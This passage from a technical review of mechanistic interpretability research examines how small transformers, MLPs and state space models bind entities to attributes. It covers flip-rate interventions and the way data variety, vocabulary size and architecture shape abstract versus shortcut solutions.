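Li and Webb conclude that varied data leads to identifiers. The 23% fits this well, because five tokens allow at most 800 different sequences (5 × 4 choices of entities, 5 × 4 of attributes and two questions), and a model could memorize every answer. But with so few tokens, the averages come from only two or three entities, whose content may not cancel out. The intervention could then fail even if the model has an identifier.

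The drop to 44% is harder to interpret. Even if the model knows that "Alice" is always an entity, it still has to bind her to the right attribute. The drop probably occurred because Li and Webb tested flip rates in their role experiments on sequences with the roles reversed, where every entity is a token that the model had only seen as an attribute. If so, the result shows that the identifier doesn't extend well to words in unfamiliar roles, but the model could still use one for ordinary sequences. This matters for natural text, where names are usually entities and foods are usually attributes.

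A second task gives clearer evidence that shortcuts can replace abstract representations. The model sees a pattern such as "cat dog cat" or "cat dog dog" and must complete "sun pen" in the same way. If some words only play the first role, the model can identify the pattern from the third word alone, without comparing it to the others. Tying every token to a role lowered the flip rate from 98% to almost zero.

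Vocabulary size had a similar effect. When models first became accurate, the flip rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. Using ten patterns instead of two raised the rate for 100 tokens from 5% to 95%. After much more training, the models with small vocabularies also developed high flip rates, so varied data may affect both whether and how soon an abstract representation appears.

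The importance of variety has theoretical support. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, transformers trained on templates filled with different symbols will work on symbols they have never seen, with a probability that approaches certainty as the number of examples grows. One condition is that no symbol fills the templates much more often than the others. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, went further by changing what each token stood for from one sequence to the next. Their transformers learned to do arithmetic with these tokens almost perfectly, even for algebraic systems absent from the training data.

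Li and Webb's results on model size seem to contradict those from Pythia and LLaMA. In the pattern task with 50 tokens, they compared a model with 86 million parameters to one with 0.5 million. The large model's flip rate was still 0% when it became accurate. The small model took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was 96% by then. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

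Both findings make sense if extra capacity helps a model learn whatever solution its data allows. With 50 tokens and two patterns, that solution can be a shortcut. Ordinary text contains far too many pairings to memorize, so a larger model may benefit more from a general method.

### What a flip rate on two pairs shows

A model that chose between the two attributes at random would have a flip rate of 50%. The 44% in the table could therefore mean that the intervention merely confuses the model, but 100% could not. A fuller report would also give how often the model kept its original answer and how often it gave some other word.

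Even a rate of 100% does not rule out that the model tells the pairs apart by token position, which is enough in any test with two pairs in a fixed layout. Li and Webb's transformer adds a learned position vector to each token at the start, so a head at the last token could find the earlier "Bob" and copy its position vector to use as the identifier.

Li and Webb found two heads in the first layer that behave roughly like this. The heads' outputs were similar whenever the question was about the same pair, regardless of the words, which is good evidence that the signal doesn't depend on content. Tests on longer sequences with filler of varying length could show whether the signal encodes more than token position.

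### Binding without attention

The network without attention is a multilayer perceptron that receives the whole sequence as one long vector. It has separate weights for each position in the sequence, so it can learn to compare the fifth token with the first and third and return the second or fourth. Its flip rate of 100% shows that attention isn't necessary for this. But the network has no obvious way to apply what it learned about the second pair to a twentieth pair. Li and Webb leave open how it implements the binding.

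Architecture matters more in longer lists. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to recall one of 32 values when given its key. State space models carry information forward in a fixed-size state instead of attending to earlier tokens. At the largest size tested, the average probability given to the right answer was 100% for the transformer, 90.3% for Mamba, a state space model, and 1.0% for H3, another state space model.

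Arora and colleagues then replaced the relevant key with a wrong one and restored the original activation at a single token before the second layer.

| Average probability of the right answer | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered list | 100% | 90.3% |
| Wrong key in the list | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Activation restored at the value | 100% | 5.4% |
| Activation restored at the question | 4.3% | 90.3% |

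By the second layer, the transformer had stored information about the key at the position of its value, for later lookup. Mamba had already moved the answer to the question's position within its first layer. It relied on a component that mixes each token with the few before it, and it failed to learn the task when this component was missing or covered only one token at a time.

These results limit Li and Webb's conclusion that data matters and architecture doesn't. Several kinds of network can bind two pairs in fixed places, but some fail with 32 pairs. However, Arora and colleagues trained on only about 100,000 sequences, so more data might have narrowed the gap.

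### From small models to pretrained ones

Because all of their training rewards binding, small models trained on one task may not be a good guide to language models. A language model learns from text in which some words are far more common than others and many predictions don't require binding. In the pattern task, Li and Webb's small models also developed heads that identify the pattern, but not the two kinds of head that other researchers had found applying it in large models.

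The order of learning may differ too. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) replaced the noun and adjective in sentences like "The dog is happy" with random vectors. Early in training, BERT-style models could identify the noun from the rest of the sentence, but by the end they did no better than chance. Li and Webb found the reverse order, with the abstract solution coming later. Pythia-1.4B also lost this ability, although Ravulapalli and Chadha found that bindings in that model became easier to read over training.

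The difference between the tasks could explain this. A model can memorize that "dog" is a noun and then no longer need the context, but it can't memorize what Ann loves if the answer changes with every prompt. In an artificial version of the noun task, Anand and colleagues found that models learned to use the context only if some words could be either a noun or an adjective. Even then, the models came to rely on memory for common words and relied more on context for rare ones.

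Their random vectors are also a stricter test of content independence than most binding experiments, which use new combinations of familiar words. An identifier could work for every common name and still fail for a name that is very rare in the training data.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) offers a way to connect the two kinds of study, though it studies a different task, comparing entities by properties such as a country's area. In its small-scale experiments, uneven word frequencies caused a phase in which models judged by frequency. The researchers then looked for the same phases in 26 checkpoints from each of four OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Running Feng and Steinhardt's interventions on Pythia's saved checkpoints would be a similar test for binding. It could show whether identifiers appear suddenly, as chain-following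 did in Wu and colleagues' model, and whether retrieval by name comes first.
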